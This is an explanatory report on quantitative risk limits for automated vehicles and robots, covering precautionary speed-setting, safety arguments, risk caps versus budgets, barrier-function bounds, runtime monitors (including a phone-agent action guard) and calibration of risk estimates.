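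The car can adjust its path as well as its speed. *Automated Driving Safety* starts from an acceptance criterion based on pedestrian accident statistics and considers how much space a car should leave to the side when passing pedestrians. It notes that human drivers make the same trade-off informally when they weigh the chance of a hidden pedestrian against the flow of traffic.

An alternative is to set the speed from explicit assumptions about what a hidden person might do, as in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023). This needs no data on how often people step out, so it is easier to apply on an unfamiliar street. However, if the assumptions are the same everywhere, the car will pass a van on an industrial estate at midnight as slowly as it passes one outside a school.

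### A jaywalker ahead and a car behind

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, generalise the method to limits on accidents, injuries and deaths. Their framework gives the car's planner constraints to obey and adapts them to the car's abilities, the conditions outside, and how well the car or other road users could control each event. A related poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, sets out the calculation as a loop:

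1. Using its sensors and its own health reports, the car describes the scene and what it can currently do.
2. Statistical models add what the sensors can't show, such as hidden people and the ways in which other road users might misbehave.
3. The car calculates the probability of each consequence for its planned driving and its planned evasive response.
4. It compares these probabilities with the norm, changes its driving or its response if necessary, and repeats the calculation until both settle.

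Both works use an example in which a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle is following the car. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely. In the simulations, the highest speed at which the car still meets the norm depends on how hard it is allowed to brake. With no vehicle behind it, the car can plan to brake harder and therefore drive faster.

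Some invented figures show the size of the effect. The car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road with another vehicle 10 metres behind. The following driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car also brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 21 metres, including its half-second brake delay, and the vehicle behind runs into it. To avoid being hit, the car must brake at no more than about 5.5 m/s², which lengthens its stopping distance to 25 metres. If it slows to 46 km/h beforehand, it can stop within 21 metres without being hit.

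Real drivers' reaction times vary, so the car has to compare probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian steps out once in 1,000 hours, and the norm permits one severe injury in 10 million hours and one light injury in 1 million hours. The norm then permits 10 severe and 100 light injuries per 100,000 step-outs. The other figures in the table are again invented.

| Speed and planned braking | Severe injuries per 100,000 step-outs | Light injuries per 100,000 step-outs |
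| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 km/h, 7 m/s² | 5 | 200 |
| 50 km/h, 5.5 m/s² | 30 | 60 |
| 46 km/h, 5.7 m/s² | 5 | 60 |
| Limit | 10 | 100 |

A limit on severe injuries alone would let the car keep to 50 km/h and brake hard, putting the people in the vehicle behind at risk. Adding a limit on light injuries makes the car slow down. This fits the 2026 paper's finding that considering several levels of injury improves safety. The paper's case study covers one kind of event and two kinds of collision, but a real street has many more of both.

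### The safety argument and its open goals

*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) lists what would have to be true for a car to meet its norm in this way. The argument has 20 goals and relies on a "situation awareness model", which represents the car's surroundings, the car's own condition, how often events occur, and how other road users interact with the car.

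| Goal | What must be true | Marked as open research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | The car is acceptably safe to operate | |
| G2 | It statistically meets the norm in operation | |
| G3 | The norm covers every loss that could occur in the operational design domain (ODD) | |
| G4 | The situation model is accurate, and its stated uncertainties are reliable | |
| G5 | A car that obeys the precautionary constraints meets the norm | |
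| G6 | Engineers have built those constraints into the situation model correctly | Yes |
| G7 | The car behaves as the extended model requires | Yes |
| G8 | The situation, exposure and interaction models are valid throughout the ODD | |
| G9 | The car stays within its ODD | |
| G10 | The perception system's outputs and reported abilities are statistically reliable | Yes |
| G11 | The vehicle's reported abilities, such as braking, are statistically reliable | Yes |
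| G12 | The software running the situation model is correct and dependable enough | Yes |
| G13 | Each sensor's reported abilities and uncertainties are reliable | Yes |
| G14 | The car has adequate methods for detecting anomalies | Yes |
| G15 | The estimated probabilities of all relevant losses are correct | Yes |
| G16 | With the constraints and the planned response, those probabilities meet the norm | Yes |
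| G17 | The simulation tools behind the estimates are reliable | Yes |
| G18 | The models match the current ODD | |
| G19 | The fleet keeps collecting data to confirm or correct the models | Yes |
| G20 | Developers recheck the models whenever the ODD changes | |

Eleven of the 20 goals are open, and all but four of the others (G3, G9, G18 and G20) depend on them. For example, G4 requires G10 to G14, and G5 requires G15 to G17. Even G9 leaves some risk, because a car may exit its ODD before detecting that it has. G3 is easier to meet than a requirement to list every hazard, because developers can add a category for all "other" losses, but they would still have to estimate how often those losses occur.

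G7 is difficult partly because the car can't run thousands of simulations for every decision. It needs a surrogate model, a simplified substitute that gives nearly the same answer almost at once. In one possible design, the planner proposes a path and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. In another, the planner uses the constraints to search for the best path. Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect the second design to perform better but need much more computation. A checker seems easier to start with, since it only has to evaluate the paths the planner proposes.

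Because the goals are separate, developers who learn that people step out more often near a certain stadium can update the exposure model without repeating the safety argument for perception. They can also collect exposure data before the automated car exists, because most of these events don't depend on its design. One exception is when people step out more readily because they have learned that the car always stops.

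Gyllenhammar (2025) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* that the method can ensure that a car makes only decisions "known to fulfil" the norm, but accepts that several questions remain open. Given the list above, this conclusion describes what the method would achieve if the open goals were met. The equation is sound and simple, but developers don't yet have reliable values to put into it for a complete car.

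### A cap for every moment or a budget to spend

The pedestrian table applies the norm to each type of road separately. A car that meets it on every road also meets it on average, usually by a wide margin. If the car spends 80% of its time on highways where it hits almost nobody, it could hit pedestrians on urban roads five times as often as the table permits and still meet the norm overall. Developers therefore have to choose between a cap, which applies at every moment, and a budget, which lets safer periods offset riskier ones.

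In the earlier example, the car spends 99% of its time at 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour and 1% in a bad state at 10⁻⁵, and the long-run limit is 2 × 10⁻⁷. The table compares three rules, the third of which combines the budget with a cap of ten times the long-run limit.

| Rule | What the car must do in the bad state | Long-run risk per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 2 × 10⁻⁷ at every moment | Cut its risk to one-fiftieth, or stay out | About 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
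| Budget averaging 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Nothing, if it spends no more than 1.01% of its time there | 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same budget, with a cap of 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Slow from 30 to 20 km/h | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The strict cap leaves half the permitted risk unused and may be impossible to meet. It also fails in an emergency. For the damaged car on the motorway, driving to the next exit and stopping in the lane each carried a risk of one serious injury in 1,000 hours, which is 5,000 times this cap, so the car would have no permitted action. Any cap therefore needs an exception that lets the car choose the least harmful option when every option exceeds it.

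A budget has the opposite weakness, because it permits almost any risk if the situation is rare enough. If the bad state took up only 0.1% of the time, its rate of serious injury could be 10⁻⁴ per hour, 500 times the long-run limit. If the car were in that state for one second in every 1,000 hours, the budget would permit a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious injury during that second. Few people in front of the car would accept that risk because the car was safe the rest of the time.

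A cap also depends on how developers divide the situations. On 30 km/h urban streets, a pedestrian appears once in 100 hours, and the cap allows one in 10,000 to be hit at 10 to 20 km/h. Suppose half of these encounters happen while the car is passing vehicles that could hide someone, which it does 1% of the time. A pedestrian then appears once in every 2 hours of passing such vehicles and once in about 200 hours elsewhere. If developers apply the same norm to each situation separately, it permits hitting one pedestrian in 500,000 beside those vehicles and one in 5,000 elsewhere.

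Dividing the streets more finely makes the cap 50 times stricter beside the van. A manufacturer could relax its limit by grouping vans with empty kerbs, and a car with better information might have to drive more slowly than one with worse information. A budget doesn't have this problem, since the average over all situations stays the same however developers divide them. If regulators want caps to be equally strict for every company, they will have to specify the situations as well as the numbers.

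Under a budget, the car might still slow down beside the van. Covering a 20-metre stretch at 20 km/h instead of 30 km/h takes 1.2 seconds longer and, with the figures for the bad state, avoids about 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per pass. Slowing down over a whole kilometre of ordinary street adds 60 seconds and avoids at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ serious injuries, the total expected over that distance. Slowing down beside the van therefore avoids at least 70 times as many injuries per second of delay. Developers who want to save time within a budget should slow the car there first. The remaining risk will be wherever reducing it takes a lot of time.

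A single car can't run such a budget by looking at its own situation, because it doesn't know how often the whole fleet will meet that situation. Developers can solve this by dividing the budget in advance. They give each kind of situation its own limit c, chosen so that

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + … ≤ long-run limit

where each w is the expected share of time in that situation. The car then only has to compare its present risk with the limit for the situation it is in. A limit of 10⁻⁵ for the bad state and 10⁻⁷ for the rest would do in the example, as long as the forecast of 1% is right. If the bad state turned out to take 1.5% of the time, the long-run risk would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter too high, even though no car had exceeded its limit. Someone has to compare the forecast with the fleet's records and tighten the limits if necessary.

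Controllers can also keep a risk budget over a much shorter period. In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a monitor tracks a safety allowance over a sliding window, and steps that leave a good margin add to the allowance.

### Fairness to the people nearby

A budget lets the car's safe hours on the motorway offset its dangerous seconds beside the van, but different people are present at each. The car's passengers get most of the benefit of a faster trip, while the child behind the van bears the risk. Koopman and Widen's objection to net harm is especially strong here. They cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. The report also suggests that automated cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, which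 would mean a lower limit near schools than elsewhere.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues anticipate the objection in their safety argument. They mainly want the fleet as a whole to meet the norm, but point out that developers can also add limits for specific situations. A car can then stay within the limits for its particular street while the fleet keeps to its average. In the equation above, developers may then not raise c for a school street in exchange for lower values elsewhere. Werling and colleagues mention a cruder measure that BMW can already take, which is to temporarily deactivate the system on certain stretches of road if field data show that its risk there is higher than expected.

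This reply works well for dangers tied to a place or time that the car can recognise. It works less well for some of the other groups that Koopman and Widen want to protect, including people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. If the car detects these people less reliably, they face extra risk in every situation, and each street could stay within its limit while they were hit more often than others. Developers would also have to set limits for the people at risk and test the perception system separately for each group.

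The reply also leaves open how high each limit should be. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* observes that the necessary public debate has not yet produced agreement on risk acceptance criteria for automated driving. Precautionary safety can convert a limit into a speed, but setting the limit for a school street is a decision about children's safety, and an engineer's wish to balance the fleet's risk budget is not enough to justify it.

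### How nuclear plants and aircraft limit both

Operators of US nuclear plants have to manage temporary increases in risk whenever they take safety equipment out of service for maintenance. The industry guideline NUMARC 93-01, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses as a way of meeting its maintenance rule, sets thresholds for the momentary core-damage frequency and the added probability of core damage, both of which risk monitors report. Under the guideline, plants should think carefully before voluntarily entering a configuration in which the frequency exceeds 10⁻³ per year, ten times the regulator's long-run benchmark of 10⁻⁴. If the added probability is below 10⁻⁶, normal work controls are enough. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the plant should take extra measures to manage the risk, and it should not normally enter a configuration above 10⁻⁵ by choice.

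Suppose maintenance raises a plant's core-damage frequency from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. This is below the momentary threshold, but the added probability reaches 10⁻⁶ after about 18 hours and 10⁻⁵ after about a week. If another job raised the frequency to 2 × 10⁻³ per year for only one hour, it would add 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. That job would be routine under a budget for added probability alone, but it would exceed the momentary threshold.

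Driverless cars could use the same pair of limits, but averaging over time is easier to defend at a power station because the same neighbours live beside it during the higher risk of maintenance and the lower risk of the months that follow. A pedestrian may encounter a particular robotaxi only once, at a moment when its risk is high. Plant operators can also plan maintenance days ahead, while a car may have less than a second's warning of a change in its situation.

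Certification rules for large passenger aircraft allow each catastrophic failure condition to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours, averaged over the operating life of every aircraft of the type. The official guidance derives this figure from the historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all systems together to cause one serious accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. The total is therefore divided in advance, much as a risk norm is divided among types of incident.

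Such an average can hide a flight with a much higher risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a main device and its backup to fail, and the backup can fail without anyone noticing. If the main device fails once in 10,000 hours and the backup is out of order on one flight in 100,000, the average is one catastrophe in a billion hours, which meets the limit. But on a flight that leaves with a failed backup, the risk is one in 10,000 per hour. Aviation engineers call this the specific risk, and the aircraft's safer flights do not reduce it for the passengers on that flight.

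European regulators added a rule for such hidden failures to their standard for large aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration adopted a similar one in 2024. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further redundancy is impractical. Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any one visible failure must have a total probability of at most one in 1,000. The design above would fail the second requirement. A main device that fails once in a million hours, with a backup that is out of order on one flight in 1,000, has the same average and would pass both numerical tests.

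The cap on a specific flight is 10,000 times as high as the limit on the average, a far larger gap than in the nuclear guideline. The cap is also a limit on the design, because a crew can't respond to a failure that nobody has noticed. Similarly, if a driverless car's sensor stops detecting dark objects without the car registering the fault, its run-time risk estimate will look normal, so developers must limit in advance both how often such a fault can be present and how dangerous the car would be while it lasts.

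## Long operation: risks that add up and dangers beyond the horizon

A driverless car that updates its plan ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each decision has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure in an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.97

Even if every step meets its limit, failure over an hour can be almost certain. To keep the hourly probability to 10⁻⁷ by adding up the risks of each step, developers would have to limit each step to 10⁻⁷ ÷ 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by testing single decisions. This limit would also halve if the car updated its plan 20 times a second instead of 10, even though the street would be no more dangerous.

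### When steps share the same danger

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality). This holds however the events are related, so adding the risks of each step gives a safe upper limit on the total risk. The sum is exact only if no two of the events can happen together. This is rarely true of successive steps because a single cause can affect many of them, as in the earlier example of a driver pulling into the car's path.

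Suppose failures come in blocks of 50 steps, so either every decision in a five-second block fails or none does. An hour then contains 720 separate chances of failure instead of 36,000, and the probability of at least one failure is 7% instead of 97%. In both cases the step probabilities add up to 3.6, which is the correct expected number of failed steps, but a fleet's crash rate includes each collision only once, however many steps it lasts. With blocks of this length, the limit on each step's failure probability could be 50 times as high, at 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

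In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015), Janson, Schmerling and Pavone measured the error for simulated robots that follow a path past obstacles while random disturbances push them off it. They planned paths with a collision probability of about 1%, checked by simulating complete journeys, and then estimated the same probability by combining the risks at separate points along the path. The table gives the averages for two of the robots.

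| Method | Robot moving in two dimensions | Robot moving in three dimensions, with momentum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulate complete journeys | 1.01% | 0.66% |
| Add the risks at all points | 22.67% | 12.26% |
| Treat the points as independent | 20.35% | 11.68% |
| Allow for having passed the previous point safely | 2.04% | 0.59% |

Using more points makes the first two shortcuts worse. Every point has at least some small risk, so the sum grows without limit, and the estimate that assumes independence approaches 100%. Using fewer points can miss an obstacle between two of them. Allowing for the previous point works much better, but it slightly underestimated the second robot's risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Simulating complete journeys avoids these errors, but in 2015, planning a path this way took roughly five to ten seconds on one processor, too long for a car approaching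 a parked van.

Overestimating the risk often changes a robot's path only slightly. Janson and colleagues point out that in a normal distribution, a one-in-10,000 deviation is only about 20% larger than a one-in-1,000 deviation, so a robot can cut its risk to a tenth by keeping slightly further from obstacles. In a narrow passage, it may not have room to do this, and the overestimate can rule out every route.

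*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) avoids the overestimate by checking the limit at each position along the path instead of calculating a total. But this brings back the original problem, because a path can stay within the limit at every position and still be dangerous overall.

### Dividing a total among the steps

Planners can also start with a risk limit for the whole path and divide it among the points along it, much as developers can divide a fleet's risk budget among situations. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) does this for a robot with seven joints, then moves any unused allowance to the points that need it.

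Suppose a path has 100 points and a total risk limit of 1%. Equal shares would allow 0.01% at each point. If 95 of the points are in open space and need only 0.001% each, they use 0.095%. The five points in a narrow gap can share the remaining 0.905%, or 0.181% each, about 18 times an equal share, and the total is still at most 1%.

This guarantee covers the whole path, even if the steps aren't independent. It assumes that the estimated risk at each point is correct and that nothing goes wrong between points. The limit applies to each path separately, so a warehouse robot that follows 1,000 such paths a day could have ten collisions a day without breaking it.

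### Bounds on ever leaving the safe set

A barrier function measures how far a system is from danger. For a car, the barrier function h might be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 3 metres, which is negative when the car is too close. If nothing is random and the controller never lets h shrink by more than a fixed fraction in one step, h can approach zero but never fall below it. A random disturbance can push h below zero in a single step.

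Stochastic barrier functions replace the guarantee with a probability. Engineers define a danger score W that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. They then look for a controller that keeps the expected next value of W from exceeding its present value. Mathematicians call such a sequence a supermartingale, which *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) explains as a process that does not increase on average. Ville's inequality then gives

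P(W ever reaches 1) ≤ W now

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever holding £1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the games continue.

Few real systems meet this condition everywhere. If the expected score can rise by up to c in each step, the bound for N steps becomes W + cN. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) derives both bounds from one theorem. In an example from *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025), c is 17/150 divided by the limit that the system must not exceed. If that limit is 100 and the permitted probability is 10%, the bound can certify at most 88 steps, even from the safest starting point. For the car with 36,000 steps and a permitted hourly probability of 10⁻⁷,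 c could be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹², the same figure that simple addition gave.

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition that allows for a margin shrinking in proportion to its size. In its simplest form, the expected next margin must be at least αh, where α is slightly below 1. If h₀ is the margin at the start and M is the largest possible margin, then

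P(leaving the safe set within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀ ÷ M) × αᴷ

With h₀ at 99% of M and α = 0.9999, the bound is 2% after ten seconds and 97% after an hour. The true probability may be much lower, but the bound can no longer show that. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a bound that also depends on the starting margin and approaches 1 over time. Better mathematics can't entirely remove this problem, because if disturbances have no maximum size, as in a normal distribution, a system will eventually leave any bounded safe set.

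A controller can also break the condition by checking the margin at the robot's average next position instead of the average margin over all the positions it might reach. Suppose a robot is walking along a path and its margin is 1 − y², where y is its distance from the centre in metres. If its average position after the next step is at the centre, the margin there is 1. But if its position varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average margin is only 0.75. Cosner and colleagues correct for this difference and test their controller on a simulated four-legged robot on a narrow path.

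Their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps from a known starting state. It assumes that the condition holds in every state and that each disturbance is independent of the last. A crosswind that pushes a robot the same way for several seconds would violate independence.

### A one-step check for long-term safety

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, control the long-term probability itself. Let F be the probability that the system stays safe throughout a chosen period if it carries on as normal. Engineers calculate F for each state in advance. While operating, the controller may choose only actions for which

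expected rate of change of F ≥ −a × (F − (1 − ε))

where ε is the tolerated probability of failure and a is a positive constant. If F is above 1 − ε, it may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches the limit. At the limit, it must not fall on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller always meets this condition, the average of F never drops below 1 − ε. The controller needs to look only one moment ahead, because F already accounts for the rest of the period.

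They tested this on a simple simulated system whose state had to stay above 1. The state started at 3, and the system's normal controller pulled it towards 0. With ε set to 10%, their method kept the average probability of safety near 90%, even when it always chose the riskiest permitted action. Three methods that restrict only the next moment let the probability fall well below that.

The proof assumes that the controller knows the exact state, the disturbance model is correct, F changes smoothly, and a permitted action always exists. The guarantee is also an average over everything that could happen after the start, so some cars could be in states where F is much lower.

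The guarantee covers the rest of the trip if the period ends when the trip does, but if the period always extends ten seconds ahead, the guarantee applies separately to each ten-second window. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per window would then allow up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ over the 360 windows in an hour. Calculating F accurately enough would be difficult in either case. The tests used 10,000 simulated journeys for each estimate, far too few to distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ from zero.

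### Counting bad steps

Some controllers accept an occasional poor decision but limit how many can occur close together. In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) classify a step as bad unless its action exceeds the barrier condition by at least δ. Their monitor counts the bad steps among the last five. When the count reaches its limit of one, the car can switch from its normal safety filter to a more cautious one, which considers the worst 5% of the positions that the car and pedestrians might occupy.

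For a window of five steps with one bad step, the car is safe at the end if it was safe at the start and the bad step falls short of the condition by no more than

δ × (μ + μ² + μ³ + μ⁴)

where μ is the fraction of the margin that could remain after a step that only just met the condition. With δ = 1, Chang and colleagues get a limit of 3.8, so four good steps can offset one that is almost four times as bad. The calculation assumes the worst order, with the bad step last. Their figures correspond to about 50 steps a second, which makes the window a tenth of a second long. Safe windows can follow one another indefinitely, so this guarantee doesn't weaken over time as the probability bounds do.

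In the hardest test, the car had to avoid three pedestrians whose positions were uncertain by up to 5 metres in each direction. Across 300 simulated runs, the two versions of the switching controller kept a safe distance 94% and 96% of the time. The normal filter alone did so 67% of the time. A strictly cautious filter reached 98%, but it passed pedestrians at a greater distance and needed about twice as much computing time. The switching controller is a good compromise, but it still failed in about one run in 20. Since the certificate rules out such failures, its assumptions must have been false in those runs. The true positions may have differed from the estimates, or a bad step may have exceeded the limit. Switching to the cautious filter also doesn't ensure that the next step will be good.

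### A threshold on each action of a phone agent

Software agents take fewer steps than cars, but a single tap can send money or reveal private photos. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard to an agent that operates a phone. The agent looks at the screen and proposes a tap, a swipe or some text. A separate model, the Guardian, gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, another model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or stop.

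The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method that doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities. Developers collect n actions labelled as harmful or harmless and choose the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions below the threshold + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 1,075 labelled actions and a budget of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 52 harmful ones. If new actions are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning their order carries no information, then on average at most 5% of proposed actions will be harmful and get through. This limit still holds if the Guardian is inaccurate, but the agent will stop more often.

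The guarantee covers the average risk of a single action, not the risk of a whole task. If 5% of actions were harmful and independent of each other, a 20-action task would have a 64% chance of including at least one harmful action. To keep the sum of the 20 risks to 1% per task, developers would need a budget of 0.05% per action. Because of the "+ 1" in the formula, they would then need at least 1,999 labelled actions, even if no harmful one got through. A budget of 10⁻⁷ per action would require about ten million.

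Exchangeability is also doubtful, because each action changes the next screen and apps change over time. Feng and colleagues keep related actions together when they divide their data, and suggest giving more weight to the apps people actually use. They don't claim that these steps fully restore the guarantee.

In one test with a 5% budget, the agent carried out harmful actions in 2.42% of steps. In another test, of the model that handles rejected actions, the agent's rate was 5.67% at the same threshold. The share of actions carried out also rose, from 90.0% to 93.3%, so that model was probably letting through some actions that the Guardian had rejected. Because the calibration covers only the Guardian's threshold, developers would have to calibrate both models together to guarantee a limit for the whole agent.

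### Safe steps towards a dead end

The opposite problem occurs when every step has a low immediate risk but the system gradually loses the ability to return to safety. Suppose a drone has a 20-minute battery and flies at 10 m/s through the air, with a 5 m/s wind behind it. It travels away from its base at 15 m/s but can return at only 5 m/s. After five minutes it is 4.5 km away and needs the remaining 15 minutes to get back. If it flies any further, it can't return. A monitor that predicts only one minute ahead won't raise the alarm until minute 19, which is 14 minutes too late.

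Wang and colleagues added a similar trap to their simulated system. If the state fell to 1.5, the controller lost all influence and the system tended to drift below 1, the edge of the safe set. The methods that restrict only the next moment ended with an average safe probability of zero. The method based on F kept it near 80%, still below the 90% target, perhaps because the sudden loss of control violates the assumption that F changes smoothly.

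Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied how far ahead a monitor must look to avoid such dead ends. Their simulated car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish before its fuel budget runs out. They deliberately gave it faulty commands, such as one that skips a checkpoint. Before the car obeys a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if the car would get too close to a collision or the road's edge, or could no longer complete its mission. After a rejection, the car follows its lane at a lower speed.

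Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. Monitors that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of the mission faults, and the car completed between 40% and 48% of missions with them. With the mission monitor, it completed 73%. The table shows Tsai and Hariri's results for different horizons. They measured wrongly rejected commands in separate runs without faults.

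| Steps ahead | Missions completed | Fallbacks per mission | Good commands wrongly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

Looking four steps ahead worked much better than looking two steps ahead, but looking further brought no clear improvement. With short horizons, the car used its fallback about three times as often and still failed more missions, because it reacted too late. Tsai and Hariri consider four steps the best compromise.

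False rejections rose to 11% at six steps and then fell to 2% at eight. Mission success in the fault-free runs was also erratic, at 83%, 67%, 83%, 67% and 100%. These are all multiples of one-sixth, as are the average numbers of fallbacks, which suggests only about six fault-free runs for each horizon. The fall at eight steps may therefore be due to chance, and the experiment is weak evidence about how a longer horizon affects false alarms.

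A longer horizon also can't make up for a poor fallback. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 missions that failed despite the monitor. The fallback started in all 30 but could not save the mission, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety. Detection was late or absent in only nine. Slowing down in lane may keep a car out of immediate danger, but it can't return the car to a checkpoint it missed.

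### Slow drift in robot tasks

A robot that handles objects can also reach a state it cannot recover from without making an obvious mistake. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* explains that a robot may misunderstand which object an instruction refers to, and that this may cause no trouble until the robot picks something up much later. The survey therefore counts reaching an unrecoverable task state as a safety failure, along with injury and damage. It uses the term "procedural safety" for keeping steps in the right order, meeting their preconditions and staying in states from which the robot can recover.

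Suppose a robot is stacking 16 boxes and places each one 3 mm off the box below. If each error is equally likely to be left or right, the top box will typically be about 12 mm off centre. If a badly calibrated camera shifts every box the same way, the top box will be 48 mm off. A monitor that allows 5 mm per placement would pass every step in both cases. By the time the stack begins to lean, adding a box and removing one may both be dangerous.

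Shared causes therefore make the total risk lower than the sum of the step risks when a robot passes an obstacle, but when errors build on one another, they make the total error much larger than independent mistakes would. To catch the drift, the monitor has to measure the position of the whole stack and check whether the robot could still take it down safely.

For tasks with a lot of physical contact, the survey finds little formal evidence of safety over many steps. According to the survey, methods that intervene when a robot becomes uncertain are also immature. A robot stacking objects can be confident about each placement even as the stack becomes unsafe, so uncertainty about the next action may be a poor warning of danger that builds up gradually.

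### How far ahead to look

A useful horizon must be at least as long as the planned response. On a wet road, the car in the earlier examples needs 2.6 seconds to stop from 30 km/h and 7.4 seconds from 100 km/h. The drone needs 15 minutes to return from 4.5 km away. A shorter horizon can still help a system reduce harm, but it may not leave enough time to prevent it.

Prediction errors also limit how far ahead a monitor can usefully look. If another road user accelerates by 1 m/s² more than predicted, the position error in metres is half the square of the time in seconds. It reaches 3.4 metres after 2.6 seconds and 27 metres, or several car lengths, after 7.4 seconds. A monitor will find possible collisions almost everywhere if it accounts for this uncertainty, and will miss real ones if it doesn't.

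The best horizon therefore depends on the danger as well as the machine. Battery use over the next 15 minutes is usually much easier to predict than a pedestrian's movements over the next 15 seconds. A drone could predict collisions a few seconds ahead and battery charge all the way to landing. With only a few seconds' warning of a low battery, it could run out of charge before it landed, while collision forecasts that extended to landing would be mostly guesses.

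Calibrated risk estimates for one-minute windows add up to the right long-run total, provided the windows don't overlap. A fleet of drones could therefore have an accurate risk record even if its monitors regularly warned too late for the drones to turn back.

Wang and colleagues' method combines a short planning horizon with a long safety horizon. The planner considers only its next few actions, but it checks them against a probability of safety that engineers have already calculated for a much longer period. That probability is valid only for the system they modelled. If a drone loses a motor or the wind strengthens, its planner needs newly calculated probabilities before it can rely on the check again.

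## Testing run-time estimates against outcomes

Developers have to check run-time estimates against what happened, but a single outcome is almost no help. If a car estimates a one-in-100,000 chance of an injury as it passes a van and nobody gets hurt, the true chance could have been zero or one in 100. Developers therefore have to pool a very large number of estimates and their outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

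A calibrated estimator's probabilities match the observed frequencies. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher estimates to occasions that end in harm than to those that don't. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful occasion received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

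Suppose a fleet passes parked vehicles a million times and injures 19 people. Ten of the injuries happen on the 100,000 passes near schools and nine on the other 900,000. The table compares four imaginary monitors.

| Monitor | Estimate near schools | Estimate elsewhere | Total injuries predicted | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same estimate everywhere | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 | 50% |
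| Right ranking, 100 times too low | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 71% |
| Wrong ranking, right total | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 | 29% |
| Right for both groups | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 19 | 71% |

A monitor that gives the same estimate everywhere can be calibrated, but it can't help a car decide where to slow down. A monitor whose estimates are all 100 times too low would help with that decision, but a car that compared its estimates with a risk limit would accept up to 100 times the permitted risk. Developers could fix this by multiplying the estimates by 100.

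The monitor with the wrong ranking predicts the right total number of injuries, so developers also have to compare predicted and actual injuries at each level of estimated risk. On the passes where it reported 10⁻⁵, its estimates implied one injury, but ten occurred. If the estimate were right, ten or more injuries would occur by chance about once in nine million such sets of passes.

Smaller errors are much harder to find. If the correct prediction is 19 injuries, the actual number will fall between about 11 and 28 roughly 95% of the time, so a prediction that is wrong by a third may well go unnoticed. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 20% either way requires observing around 100 injuries, or more than five million passes.

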